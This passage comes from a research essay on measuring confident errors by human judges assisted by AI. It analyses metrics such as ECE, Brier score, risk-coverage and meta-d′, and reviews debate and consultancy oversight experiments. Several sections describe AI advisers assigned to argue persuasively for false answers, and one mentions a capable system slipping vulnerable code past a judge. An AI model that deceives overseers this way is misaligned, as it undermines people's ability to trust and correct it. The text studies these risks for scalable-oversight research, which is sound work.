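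The error rate among confident verdicts is more useful to someone who has just received one and wants to know how far to trust it. Traub and colleagues give the example of a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted. But the rate doesn't reflect how many confident verdicts there are. If the assisted judges had got only 4 of their 80 confident verdicts wrong, the rate would have fallen from 10 to 5 percent even though the number of unchecked mistakes would have doubled.

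The confident share of errors is the fraction of mistakes a reviewer would miss by looking only at hesitant verdicts. When judges work without the assistant, a reviewer who reads every verdict below 90 percent confidence sees 32 of the 34 errors, compared with 8 of 24 when they work with it. This measure can mislead badly because its denominator shrinks when the assistant corrects errors. If an assistant corrected all 32 hesitant errors and left the 2 confident ones, the confident share would rise from 6 to 100 percent, although every change was an improvement.

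Mean confidence when wrong has the same problem, and in that example it would rise from 0.62 to 0.90. It needs no threshold, so every wrong verdict contributes, but it hides the spread. Ten errors at 80 percent have the same mean as five at 60 and five at 100, but only the second set contains any confident errors. Reporting mean confidence on right verdicts as well helps. In the constructed data, that rises from 0.68 to 0.85, so assistance raised confidence by about 17 points on right verdicts and 18 on wrong ones.

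In experiments that control the advice, researchers often use the number of questions with wrong advice as the denominator. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) defines over-reliance as the fraction of those questions on which the final decision was wrong. This definition counts hesitant and confident mistakes equally. Counting only the confident ones would show how often wrong advice leaves a judge confidently wrong. Readers would still need to know how often the assistant gives wrong advice to draw conclusions about its use outside the experiment.

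Errors in the answer key can also distort all of these measures. Traub and colleagues looked at the images that two classifiers got wrong with the highest confidence in a standard benchmark, and found that the images were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. Something similar could easily happen with human judges. If the key is wrong on 2 of 100 questions, well-informed judges will appear to make 2 confident errors. Confident errors are usually few enough for the experimenter to read every one.

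### When confidence rises for good reason

One objection to counting confident errors is that the count rises whenever people become more confident, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Calibrated judges are wrong on one in ten of the verdicts they are 90 percent sure of. If an assistant gives them good grounds to be 90 percent sure on 80 questions instead of 20, their confident errors rise from 2 to 8, even though they are still calibrated and their accuracy has risen from 66 to 84 percent.

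The objection is correct about the count on its own, so a study should report it together with the error rate among confident verdicts. In the calibrated example that rate stays at 10 percent. In the constructed data it doubles, which calibrated confidence can't explain. Of the 16 confident errors, 8 are what calibrated judges would make if they gave that many confident verdicts. The other 8 are excess. (This excess of 8 per hundred verdicts equals the expected calibration error of 0.08, because the assisted judges are miscalibrated only at 90 percent.)

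The number of confident errors per verdict equals the error rate among confident verdicts times the share of verdicts that are confident. That is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 without the assistant and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 with it. The result is eight times higher with the assistant because the error rate among confident verdicts doubles and the share of confident verdicts quadruples.

### How many verdicts a study needs

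The error rate among confident verdicts is much harder to measure than the count of confident errors. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two groups had the same rate. For the counts, 2 of 100 against 16 of 100, that probability is about 0.0008, so chance is a poor explanation. For the error rates among confident verdicts, 2 of 20 against 16 of 80, it is about 0.5. The difference of 10 percentage points between these rates has a standard error of 8, mostly because the unassisted judges gave so few confident verdicts.

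A study of this size could therefore show that assistance produced more confident errors, but not that confident verdicts had become less reliable. Answering the objection requires showing the second. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experimenter would need about 65 verdicts per group to compare the number of confident errors, and about 650 per group to compare the error rate among confident verdicts. Both figures assume independent verdicts, so real experiments need more.

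Comparing the assisted judges' accuracy with their stated confidence takes fewer verdicts. The previous section did this for their 80 confident verdicts. The comparison can show that the judges are overconfident, but not that they would have been less overconfident without assistance.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, and a different choice can reverse the result. At a threshold of 60 percent, every verdict in the constructed data counts as confident, and the number of confident errors falls from 34 to 24 with assistance. At 95 percent, neither group has any confident errors. An experimenter who picks the threshold after seeing the data could report a harm, a benefit or no difference. It is better to set the threshold in advance, based on the consequences of errors.

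Suppose that reviewing a verdict costs 1, that a missed error costs x, and that a reviewer always finds the mistake. If a verdict has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)x. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

(1 − p)x < 1, or p > 1 − 1/x.

The threshold for a calibrated judge is 75 percent if a missed error costs as much as 4 reviews, 90 percent if it costs as much as 10, and 99 percent if it costs as much as 100.

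Consider an organisation that accepts every verdict at or above 90 percent confidence and reviews the rest. If a review costs 1 unit and a missed error costs x units, each hundred verdicts cost 80 + 2x without the assistant (80 reviews and 2 missed errors) and 20 + 16x with it (20 reviews and 16 missed errors). The assistant removes 60 reviews but adds 14 missed errors, so it saves money if x is below 60/14, or about 4.3, and increases the total cost if x is higher. At x = 3 it lowers the cost from 86 to 68, and at x = 10 it raises the cost from 100 to 180.

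At x = 10, the organisation is following the formula exactly. Reviewing everything would have cost it 100, so trusting the assisted judges' confidence costs it an extra 80.

An organisation that knew the true error rate could avoid most of this loss. If it knows that verdicts given at "90 percent" are right only 80 percent of the time, it should accept the assisted judges' confident verdicts only while 0.2x is below 1, which means x below 5. Above that, it should review everything and pay 100. With this policy, the most it can lose compared with using unassisted judges is 10 per hundred verdicts, at x = 5.

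The break-even point also depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 90 percent of them, some hesitant errors get through as well. Hesitant errors are more common without the assistant, so the break-even point rises from 4.3 to about 5.2.

This arithmetic works only if the judges state probabilities. Carro and colleagues used a confidence scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). A person who enters 75 on that scale may not mean that they have a 75% chance of being right, so an experimenter has to find out from the data how often such verdicts are right before setting a threshold based on how harmful mistakes are.

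### Selective accuracy and coverage

Researchers who study classifiers with a reject option usually look at many thresholds at once. For each threshold, coverage is the share of verdicts kept, and selective accuracy is the share of kept verdicts that are right. Selective risk, the error rate among confident verdicts, is one minus selective accuracy. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve that plots risk against coverage to El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010.

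At the 90 percent threshold, the unassisted judges have a selective accuracy of 90 percent at 20 percent coverage, and the assisted judges have 80 percent at 80 percent coverage. The unassisted judges' accuracy is measured on far fewer verdicts, so the higher figure doesn't show that they are better. Comparing the groups at the same coverage is fairer, and it also suits an organisation with a limited number of reviewers.

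| Verdicts kept, most confident first | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 30% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 66% | 76% |

Where verdicts tie on confidence, the table assumes the experimenter keeps some of them at random. The curves cross at 30 percent coverage. An organisation that can review more than 70 of every 100 verdicts gets better results from unassisted judges, and one that can review fewer gets better results with the assistant. The assisted judges' curve is flat up to 80 percent coverage because their 80 confident verdicts all have the same confidence rating, so a stricter threshold can't separate the correct ones from the mistakes.

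*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports this measure for people who judged debates between language models about stories the judges had not read. The judges could state a confidence from 5 to 95 percent. When they read finished debates, their accuracy was 88 percent overall and 94 percent on the 65 percent of questions where they were at least 75 percent confident. It follows that about 4 in every 100 verdicts were wrong despite confidence of 75 percent or more, and that these made up roughly a third of all errors.

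Carro and colleagues applied the same procedure to verdicts pooled from two debate conditions and gained much less. Accuracy was 61.3 percent with no filter, 74.0 percent at a confidence threshold of 75 and only 75.0 percent at 85, where coverage was 27.6 percent. More confident verdicts were clearly right more often, but a quarter of those kept at the threshold of 85 were still wrong, or about 7 percent of all verdicts. All the verdicts came after a debate, so these figures alone can't show whether debate made confidence a better or worse guide to accuracy.

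Some researchers reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this area as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to a few confident failures. If the most confident prediction is wrong, selective risk starts at 100 percent and falls only gradually as coverage increases. In one of their examples, a method scored better on area despite being both less accurate and worse at ranking its own predictions. The extra weight also makes the result depend on a handful of verdicts, any of which may be counted as wrong because of an error in the answer key, though someone worried about confident errors might still welcome it.

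Their alternative is the area under the generalised risk, which averages confident errors per verdict over all levels of coverage. Lower is better for both this area and the older one. On the constructed data, the new area improves from 0.146 to 0.104 and the older one from 0.243 to 0.204. Both include the thresholds at which the organisation accepts nearly every verdict, where the assisted judges' higher accuracy outweighs their confident mistakes. They are reasonable summaries of overall performance but a poor way to find out whether people are more confident when they are wrong.

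### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, use a separate set of measures. They call a judgement about the world type 1 and a judgement about whether one's own answer is right type 2. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* sorts type 2 judgements into four cases, including hits (high confidence in a right answer) and false alarms (high confidence in a wrong answer). The false-alarm rate is therefore the confident share of errors, and the hit rate is the confident share of right verdicts. In the constructed data, the false-alarm rate rises from 6 to 67 percent and the hit rate rises from 27 to 84 percent.

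Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the type 2 ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means that it separates them completely. With only two confidence levels, the area is

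(1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2,

which is 0.61 for the unassisted judges and 0.59 for the assisted ones. A difference of 0.02 is well within the noise for groups of this size. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both shot up, and the area depends only on the gap between them.

The area uses only the order of the confidence ratings. If the assisted judges had said 99 percent instead of 90, the area would still be 0.59. This helps when judges use an arbitrary rating scale or when some people habitually choose higher numbers than others, but it also means the area cannot detect overconfidence.

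The area also depends on accuracy, as *The future of metacognition research* points out. *How to measure metacognition* explains why with an extreme case. A person who guesses on a two-choice task gets half the answers right by luck and cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones by introspection. More accurate judges should have larger areas, so an area that stays the same while accuracy rises is a sign that the judges' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than expected at their new accuracy.

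Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. It builds on d′, which measures how well a person tells two possibilities apart as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal introspector would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. According to *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, the ideal ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1. A lower ratio means that the confidence rating did not reflect some of the evidence the person had when choosing the answer, and a higher one means that the rating drew on extra evidence.

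If we again assume that the two answers in the constructed data are correct equally often and that judges do equally well on both, d′ rises from 0.83 to 1.41 with assistance, meta-d′ falls from about 1.36 to 1.14, and the ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The lower ratio reveals a loss that the area almost entirely misses. However, the estimate is fragile. If the unassisted judges had made 4 confident errors instead of 2, with the same hit rate, their ratio would have been about 1. The method also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve, which suits faint patterns on a screen better than arguments about a contract.

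### Confidence-weighted accuracy

Some studies report accuracy with more weight on confident verdicts, and the name covers two different calculations. In the first, the experimenter adds up the confidence attached to right verdicts and divides by the total confidence:

weighted share right = Σcy/Σc,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. On the constructed data this rises from 0.68 to 0.77. It equals ordinary accuracy plus the covariance between confidence and correctness, divided by mean confidence. That extra amount is 2.2 percentage points for the unassisted judges and 1.1 for the assisted ones. Confidence became half as informative by this measure, but a reader who sees only 0.68 and 0.77 would never notice.

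The weighted share also does not depend on the overall level of confidence. Judges who always say 60 percent and judges who always say 100 percent both get a score equal to their accuracy.

The other calculation, mean signed confidence, averages confidence after counting it as positive when the verdict is right and negative when it is wrong. It rises from 0.24 to 0.46 with assistance. A verdict at 90 percent confidence adds 0.9 if right and subtracts 0.9 if wrong, so a confident correct verdict cancels out an equally confident error.

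It is also an improper score. Suppose that a judge believes the verdict has probability p of being right and states confidence c. The expected score is

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c.

This is a straight line in c with slope 2p − 1, so whenever p is above one half, the judge does best by stating complete certainty. On a two-answer question, judges choose the answer they think more likely, so p is never below one half, and claiming certainty always has an expected score at least as high as reporting p. A judge who is 70 percent sure has an expected score of 0.28 for reporting 70 percent and 0.40 for claiming certainty. The linear score in the previous section has the same slope and the same flaw.

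Mean signed confidence is flawed even if nobody tries to game it, because an assistant that only makes judges surer will improve the score as long as most verdicts are right. Suppose the assisted judges had said 100 percent on their 80 confident verdicts and still got 16 of them wrong. Their score would rise from 0.46 to 0.50. If they had claimed certainty about every verdict, it would be 0.52, the highest value possible at 76 percent accuracy.

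Measures of change can have the same problem. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a truth-aligned confidence shift, which compares confidence weighted by correctness before and after the session. A positive average shows that confidence moved towards the truth overall, but some judges may still have become surer of their mistakes.

Signed confidence does suit confidence-weighted voting, where a group gets a two-answer question right when its members' signed confidences add up to more than zero. Carro and colleagues found that, after a debate, group accuracy was 65.3 percent with weighted votes and 62.5 percent with ordinary votes.

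### Agent score difference

All the measures so far describe the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that when the purpose of oversight is to train honest AI systems, we should instead measure whether an adviser gets more reward by telling the truth.

Their argument against using judge accuracy as a measure resembles the reason for the coin toss in consultancy. Judges can score well just by agreeing with a reliable adviser. In a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, the adviser picks an answer and the judge believes it completely. Accuracy would be excellent with current language models, since the model they tested picked the right answer more than 90 percent of the time in a sample of school mathematics problems. But the judge would also believe every wrong answer a dishonest adviser picked.

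Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose running each question twice, once with an adviser arguing for the true answer and once with an adviser arguing for the false one. Each time, the experimenter records the probability that the judge gives to the adviser's answer. The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the judge's belief in the true answer after hearing the case for it, and p(false) is the judge's belief in the false answer after hearing the case for that. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate sessions. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in natural logarithms. An adviser trained on this reward gains 0.29 by being truthful. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

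A judge with no adviser can serve as a baseline. An AI rewarded for agreeing with this judge would do best by arguing for whatever the judge already believes, so the difference is the log of the judge's odds on the true answer. If the judge assigns 57 percent probability to the true answer unaided, the difference is 0.29. Letting that judge hear the adviser in the example therefore creates no more incentive for honesty than leaving the judge alone.

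In a debate where both sides speak at the same time and have equal ability, the two sessions would produce the same transcript. Then p(false) is 1 − p(true), and the agent score difference becomes another way of scoring the judge. In consultancy, p(false) need not equal 1 − p(true), so the difference does more than score the judge. An experiment that assigns the adviser's answer by coin toss has sessions of both kinds, so researchers can estimate the difference if they recorded the judges' probabilities. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend using a version based on the Brier score in practice, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

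The measure can't replace a count of confident errors. A judge who ends up 95 percent sure of whatever the adviser argues has an agent score difference of zero, and so does a judge who stays at 50 percent throughout. If the adviser is wrong half the time, the first judge makes 50 confident errors per hundred verdicts and the second makes none. Both judges are equally useless for training, because neither gives the adviser any reason to be honest, but the first is far more dangerous to anyone who acts on the verdicts.

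The result also depends on how well a model can argue for a falsehood when instructed to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes current models can imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well. They suggest looking at the questions with the worst differences as well as the average, because a highly capable system might need to succeed only once, for example by getting a single piece of vulnerable code past the judge.

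## Debate experiments with judges who lack the experts' information

Much of the evidence on debate judges' calibration comes from two experiments in which the judges could not read the story the question was about. Michael and colleagues used human experts to argue for the answers, and ran a comparison with GPT-4 in their place. Khan and colleagues used only language models as experts. In both experiments, human judges were right more often after a debate between the strongest experts than after a consultancy, and both papers also report better calibration. The published figures support the gain in accuracy better than the gain in calibration. The results also differ on whether debate judges are overconfident or underconfident.

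### Human and AI experts

Michael and colleagues had nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates on its debate team, take turns as experts and judges. In each session, the judge first read the question and two possible answers, then gave a probability for each answer. The experts then wrote arguments that could include short verified quotations from the story. After every round, the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to continue. At the end, everyone saw the correct answer.

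The judges' first probabilities were between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates. They made almost no confident errors at first, so any at the end developed during the session. A rise in confident errors was close to inevitable under every protocol, so the useful comparison is between protocols.

The scoring rule also shaped the judges' confidence. The researchers set the penalty for each extra round at 0.05 so that a judge who was 90 percent confident would still gain from a round that added only two percentage points. Judges who followed this incentive would continue until they were very sure or saw no point in another round, which should push many final probabilities towards the top of the scale.

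| Final verdicts | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average score, with the penalty | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is just significant (p = 0.04), and remained so when the researchers controlled for differences between judges. But they collected the 413 sessions in stages, adding consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the AI experts in July. By then the judges had seen the correct answer after many human debates and were still learning the other formats. This practice could improve calibration in human debate regardless of the protocol's merits.

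With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, there was no detectable difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy, probably in part because GPT-4 argued badly for false answers. Judges were right in 87 percent of sessions when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human consultants were much better at defending wrong answers, and deceived the judge in 40 percent of the sessions in which they did so.

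Human debate also had the lowest ECE. Chance inflates ECE more in smaller samples, but the difference in sample size explains little of the gap. If verdicts were spread evenly over five bins, perfectly calibrated judges would have an ECE of about 0.06 in 154 sessions and 0.07 to 0.08 in 76 to 96 sessions. The rest of the gap may be real, although groups this small could easily differ by a few hundredths by chance.

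To get more data into each bin, Michael and colleagues also drew calibration curves from the probabilities that judges gave on every turn. By this measure, AI debate had the lowest ECE of the four settings, although its final verdicts had an ECE of 0.16. The researchers attribute the low figure to the many probabilities in AI debates that lay between 50 and 60 percent, where judges were better calibrated than elsewhere. It is not a success for AI debate, because the debates conveyed almost no information per round and so gave judges little reason to change their probabilities.

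The curves show overconfidence between 90 and 100 percent in all four settings. Below 90 percent, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy. The final verdicts show similar overconfidence at the top of the scale. When judges of human debates ended with at least 95 percent confidence, they were wrong 12 percent of the time, while calibrated judges would have been wrong at most 5 percent of the time.

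The number of confident errors per hundred verdicts depends on both that rate and how often judges were that sure. If they were that sure half the time, they made 6 confident errors per hundred verdicts, more than a third of all their mistakes. The researchers traced 3 of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debate to a bad question, so not every mistake was the judge's fault. But in 6 of the 24, the judge had stopped after one round, before either expert could reply to the other.

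In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker says the aim is for judges to settle such a debate with high confidence only if it has given them a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. An error rate of 12 percent among nearly certain verdicts falls well short of that aim.

### What the log score adds

Michael and colleagues note that in three of the four settings, the average judge would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start, which scores −1, than by completing the session. They attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds. Adding 0.05 per round back to the score removes the penalty and leaves an approximate log score for the verdicts.

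| Approximate log score, in bits | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' own confidence, penalty removed | −0.76 | −1.04 | −1.01 | −0.95 |
| Constant confidence equal to accuracy | −0.63 | −0.83 | −0.76 | −0.72 |

The second row gives the score for the same verdicts if the judges had stated their group's accuracy every time, for example 74 percent in every human consultancy. It is better than the first row in all four columns, human debate included. By this measure the judges' confidence ratings did more harm than good, even in the setting with the best ECE. (The comparison flatters the constant rating a little, because nobody knew the group's accuracy in advance.)

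Human consultancy is the most striking case. A calibrated judge who always reported 74 percent confidence would gain about 0.17 bits per session over a coin flip. The real judges lost about 0.04 bits on this estimate, whereas the paper reports an average gain of 0.01 bits per round, or about 0.04 over four rounds. The two figures may differ because of rounding or because of how the researchers averaged over rounds. On either figure, the judges' log score was close to that of a coin flip, even though they were right about three times out of four.

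An average score of −1.04 means that judges were overconfident at some confidence levels. Too much hesitation cannot explain it, because calibrated judges average at least −1 on two-answer questions, and judges who are right more often than they claim do even better.

The number of confident errors needed to produce the published log score depends on how extreme they were. Judges gave 25 wrong verdicts in the 96 human consultancies. If they had reported 92 percent confidence every time, their log score would be −1.04 and their ECE 0.18, both very close to the real values, and all 25 errors would count as confident at a 90 percent threshold. If they had instead reported 74 percent every time except for four wrong verdicts at 99 percent, the log score would be almost as bad, at −1.02, but the ECE would be only about 0.07. The published ECE of 0.17 therefore fits widespread overconfidence better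 than a few extreme errors, though many mixtures of the two would fit as well.

The same calculation works for human debate. Judges who were right 84 percent of the time and always reported 95 percent confidence would have a log score of −0.75 and an ECE of 0.11, almost exactly the real figures. Real judges varied their confidence, so these examples show only that ordinary overconfidence near the top of the scale is enough to produce the results.

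The log score is also noisy in samples of this size, because a few wrong verdicts account for most of the total. If the judges were about as confident as in these examples, the standard error is roughly 0.16 for human consultancy and 0.13 for human debate. The difference of 0.28 between the two is about 1.4 standard errors, so it is weaker evidence for debate than the difference in accuracy. The scores are also too noisy to conclude that judges in consultancy did worse than they would have by always reporting 50%.

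The error analysis suggests why consultancy judges did not become more doubtful. In 13 of the 25 mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge in that position sees quotations that support the answer and none that contradict it, just as they would with an honest consultant.

### Language models as experts on a larger scale

Khan and colleagues hired people only as judges. They started with 30 and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo played all the experts in the main test, and a selection step picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Every session had three rounds. In static sessions the judge read a finished transcript, and in interactive ones the judge could question the experts as the session went on. The judges got no feedback on their answers after the initial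 training.

The test produced 953 judgments on 47 questions. Judges were right in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies, and debate's advantage was significant in both static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) sessions. People who saw only the question and the answers were right 60 percent of the time. Seven smaller, earlier experiments with other prompts and models gave similar results. Accuracy in static debate ranged from 86 to 92 percent over the whole series.

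The selective accuracy reported earlier came from static debate, where judges were right on 94 percent of the verdicts they gave with at least 75 percent confidence. Those verdicts made up 65 percent of the total. Overall accuracy was 88 percent, so the other verdicts must have been right about 77 percent of the time, although judges had less than 75 percent confidence in each of them. The confidence scale stopped at 95 percent, so the confident group could have been overconfident by at most one point. These figures support the paper's finding that judges were underconfident in debate.

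### Better calibration or better accuracy?

Khan and colleagues conclude that judges are better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, citing the lower Brier scores in debate as evidence. But the Brier score also falls when judges are right more often, as Murphy's decomposition shows. If judges were right in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies, and always gave those figures as their confidence, they would be perfectly calibrated under both protocols, yet their Brier scores would be 0.106 and 0.172.

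The gap in accuracy is large enough to hide severe miscalibration when Brier scores are compared. Debate judges could have reported 63 percent confidence every time, 25 points below their accuracy, and their Brier score of 0.168 would still have been slightly better than that of the perfectly calibrated consultancy judges. The figures for static debate imply that the real judges had a lower Brier score, about 0.10 to 0.14, assuming that confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones within either the confident or the hesitant group.

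The paper's calibration curves are better evidence, because they compare confidence directly with accuracy. But a detail in its appendix complicates the conclusion, because judges were only slightly more confident in debates than in consultancies, although they were right ten percentage points more often. Average confidence minus accuracy must therefore have been several points lower in debate. Calibration would have improved if, for example, judges went from 7 points overconfident in consultancy to 2 points underconfident in debate, but worsened if they went from 1 point overconfident to 8 points underconfident. Someone worried about confident errors would welcome either change, because underconfident judges send more of their mistakes to review.

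A similar problem affects the finding that debate had higher selective accuracy than consultancy at every rejection threshold. Debate is already ten points more accurate when no verdicts are rejected. Showing that confidence is a better guide to correctness in debate would require a gap that widens as the threshold rises, or an improvement on a measure that controls for accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy and Brier scores varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, where the wide spread came mainly from sessions with an incorrect consultant. They interpret the smaller spread in debate as lower variation in calibration, but a judge's Brier score, like the group's, also depends on accuracy. Some of the extra spread in consultancy would also appear by chance, even if all the judges were equally good. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts, of which perhaps 23 followed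 a debate and 11 followed an incorrect consultant. If every judge had a true accuracy of 88 percent in debate, their observed accuracies would still have a standard deviation of 7 points. With 11 sessions and a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard deviation would be 14 points.

Combining judges' verdicts tests more directly whether their confidence indicated accuracy. Between four and eight people judged each question under each protocol, and the researchers tried several ways of combining their answers. Weighting votes by confidence worked best under every protocol, and raised accuracy in debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. If wrong judges had been as sure as right ones, the weights should have added little to a simple majority vote. With only 47 questions, the difference between 95 and 98 percent is one or two questions. The gain also depends on combining several judges'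 answers, so an organisation that relies on one judge per question would not benefit from it.

The researchers read all 161 wrong verdicts and found that about five were slips, in which the judge's written explanation supported one answer but the judge recorded the other. Five slips hardly affect accuracy, but they could matter in a count of confident errors, because the total may be small and a judge who presses the wrong button may be quite certain of the answer they meant to choose.

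### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments' findings on confidence differ only at the top of the scale, where just one set of judges was clearly overconfident. Michael and colleagues also found underconfidence in human debate for all probabilities below 90 percent taken together.

The 95 percent limit on confidence in the later experiment explains some of this, since judges there could not claim 99 percent. It cannot explain all of it, because the judges of human debates who ended at 95 percent or more would still have been seven points overconfident if their scale had stopped at 95.

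The switch from human to AI experts also cannot be the whole explanation, because judges in the earlier experiment were overconfident above 90 percent in the GPT-4 sessions too. Feedback does not explain the difference either, since the overconfident judges were the ones who saw the correct answer after every session and competed on a proper score, which should have made them better calibrated.

A more promising explanation is that Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. This wouldn't harm the calibration of a perfectly rational judge, but a judge who overreacts to each new argument and stops when nearly certain will tend to stop just after an overreaction. The wrong verdicts show signs of this. Besides the 6 judges of human debates who stopped after one round, 2 of the 24 stopped immediately after changing sides, so the experts could not answer their new reasoning. Khan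 and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to avoid early stopping.

Other differences could contribute. The later experiment used screened judges, a procedure refined over five weeks, and only questions that earlier readers of the story had rated as unambiguous. An experimenter could isolate the effect of stopping by showing the same transcripts to two groups, one that chooses when to stop and one that reads to the end.

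### Non-programmers judging code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a smaller project at New York University that gave judges full access to the material but chose people who could not understand it. Five people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. GPT-4-Turbo helped them in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus helped them in the second, which used harder questions. Each pilot had 10 debates and 10 consultancies.

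| | Accuracy | Mean probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, debate | 80% | 75.5% |
| First pilot, consultancy | 100% | 82% |
| Second pilot, debate | 80% | 65.5% |
| Second pilot, consultancy | 90% | 70% |

The researchers recorded confidence as the probability a judge gave to the right answer. The average mixes accuracy with confidence, so it can't show how sure the judges were when they were wrong. The one exception is the consultancy in the first pilot, where every verdict was right, so the average reflects only confidence. Those judges were underconfident by 18 points, though they gave only ten verdicts.

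The second pilot also shows how easily a coin toss can produce an uneven split in a small sample. Judges assigned the right answer an average probability of 65.6 percent after a correct consultant and 87.5 percent after an incorrect one. The overall mean of 70 percent implies that eight of the ten consultants were correct and two were incorrect, so the 87.5 percent figure comes from only two sessions.

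The researchers dropped the project and did not count it as evidence against debate. Judges did so well in consultancy because the models could not argue persuasively for false answers. A study of confident error needs an adviser who can make judges confident in wrong answers.

### Debates over stories the judges could skim

None of these experiments compared judges' calibration with and without arguments while keeping the evidence the same. Two earlier experiments, with arguments written by people, made a similar comparison. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds with the full story. Some also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, and some saw the quotations and an argument for each side. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further.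 Judges earned a bonus for each right answer, and the paper reports no confidence ratings.

The follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and did record confidence. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered on a seven-point slider, with strong confidence in one answer or the other at the ends and abstention in the middle. The payments initially rewarded abstaining below 60 percent confidence and choosing the strongest rating from 70 percent. The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so the researchers raised these thresholds to 75 and 85 percent for later rounds.

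| After the counter-arguments | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive to abstain, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak incentive to abstain, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the weak incentive, judges who read the arguments were confidently wrong more often than those who saw only quotations, and confidently right less often. One would expect this if arguments mislead people and make them more confident in their wrong answers. Under the strong incentive, judges who read the arguments were confidently wrong slightly less often. Neither difference is reliable, because the arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or on the slider ratings.

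Only the payment incentive, not anything the debaters wrote, had a significant effect on the judges' confidence ratings (p < 0.01). The same judges worked under the weak incentive first and were then explicitly reminded that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer, so the new payments, the reminder and practice may each have contributed.

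## Debate experiments with prior beliefs and biased arguments

Judges who couldn't read the story started near 50 percent because they had no other basis for an answer. People who oversee AI systems often have opinions already, and an AI may argue in ways that exploit their weaknesses. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 each studied one of these problems and recorded the judges' confidence. In two of them, a single adviser left accuracy almost unchanged but made judges much more confident. Debate did better than a single adviser in both, although in at least one it also made some people more confident in their mistakes. In the third, judges who reported high confidence were wrong more often than right.

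### Opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge read a factual claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then followed either three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o or three rounds with a single GPT-4o consultant arguing for an assigned answer. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The AIs could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judges could not open them. Afterwards, the judges answered and rated their confidence again.

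| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 | 448 | 448 |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
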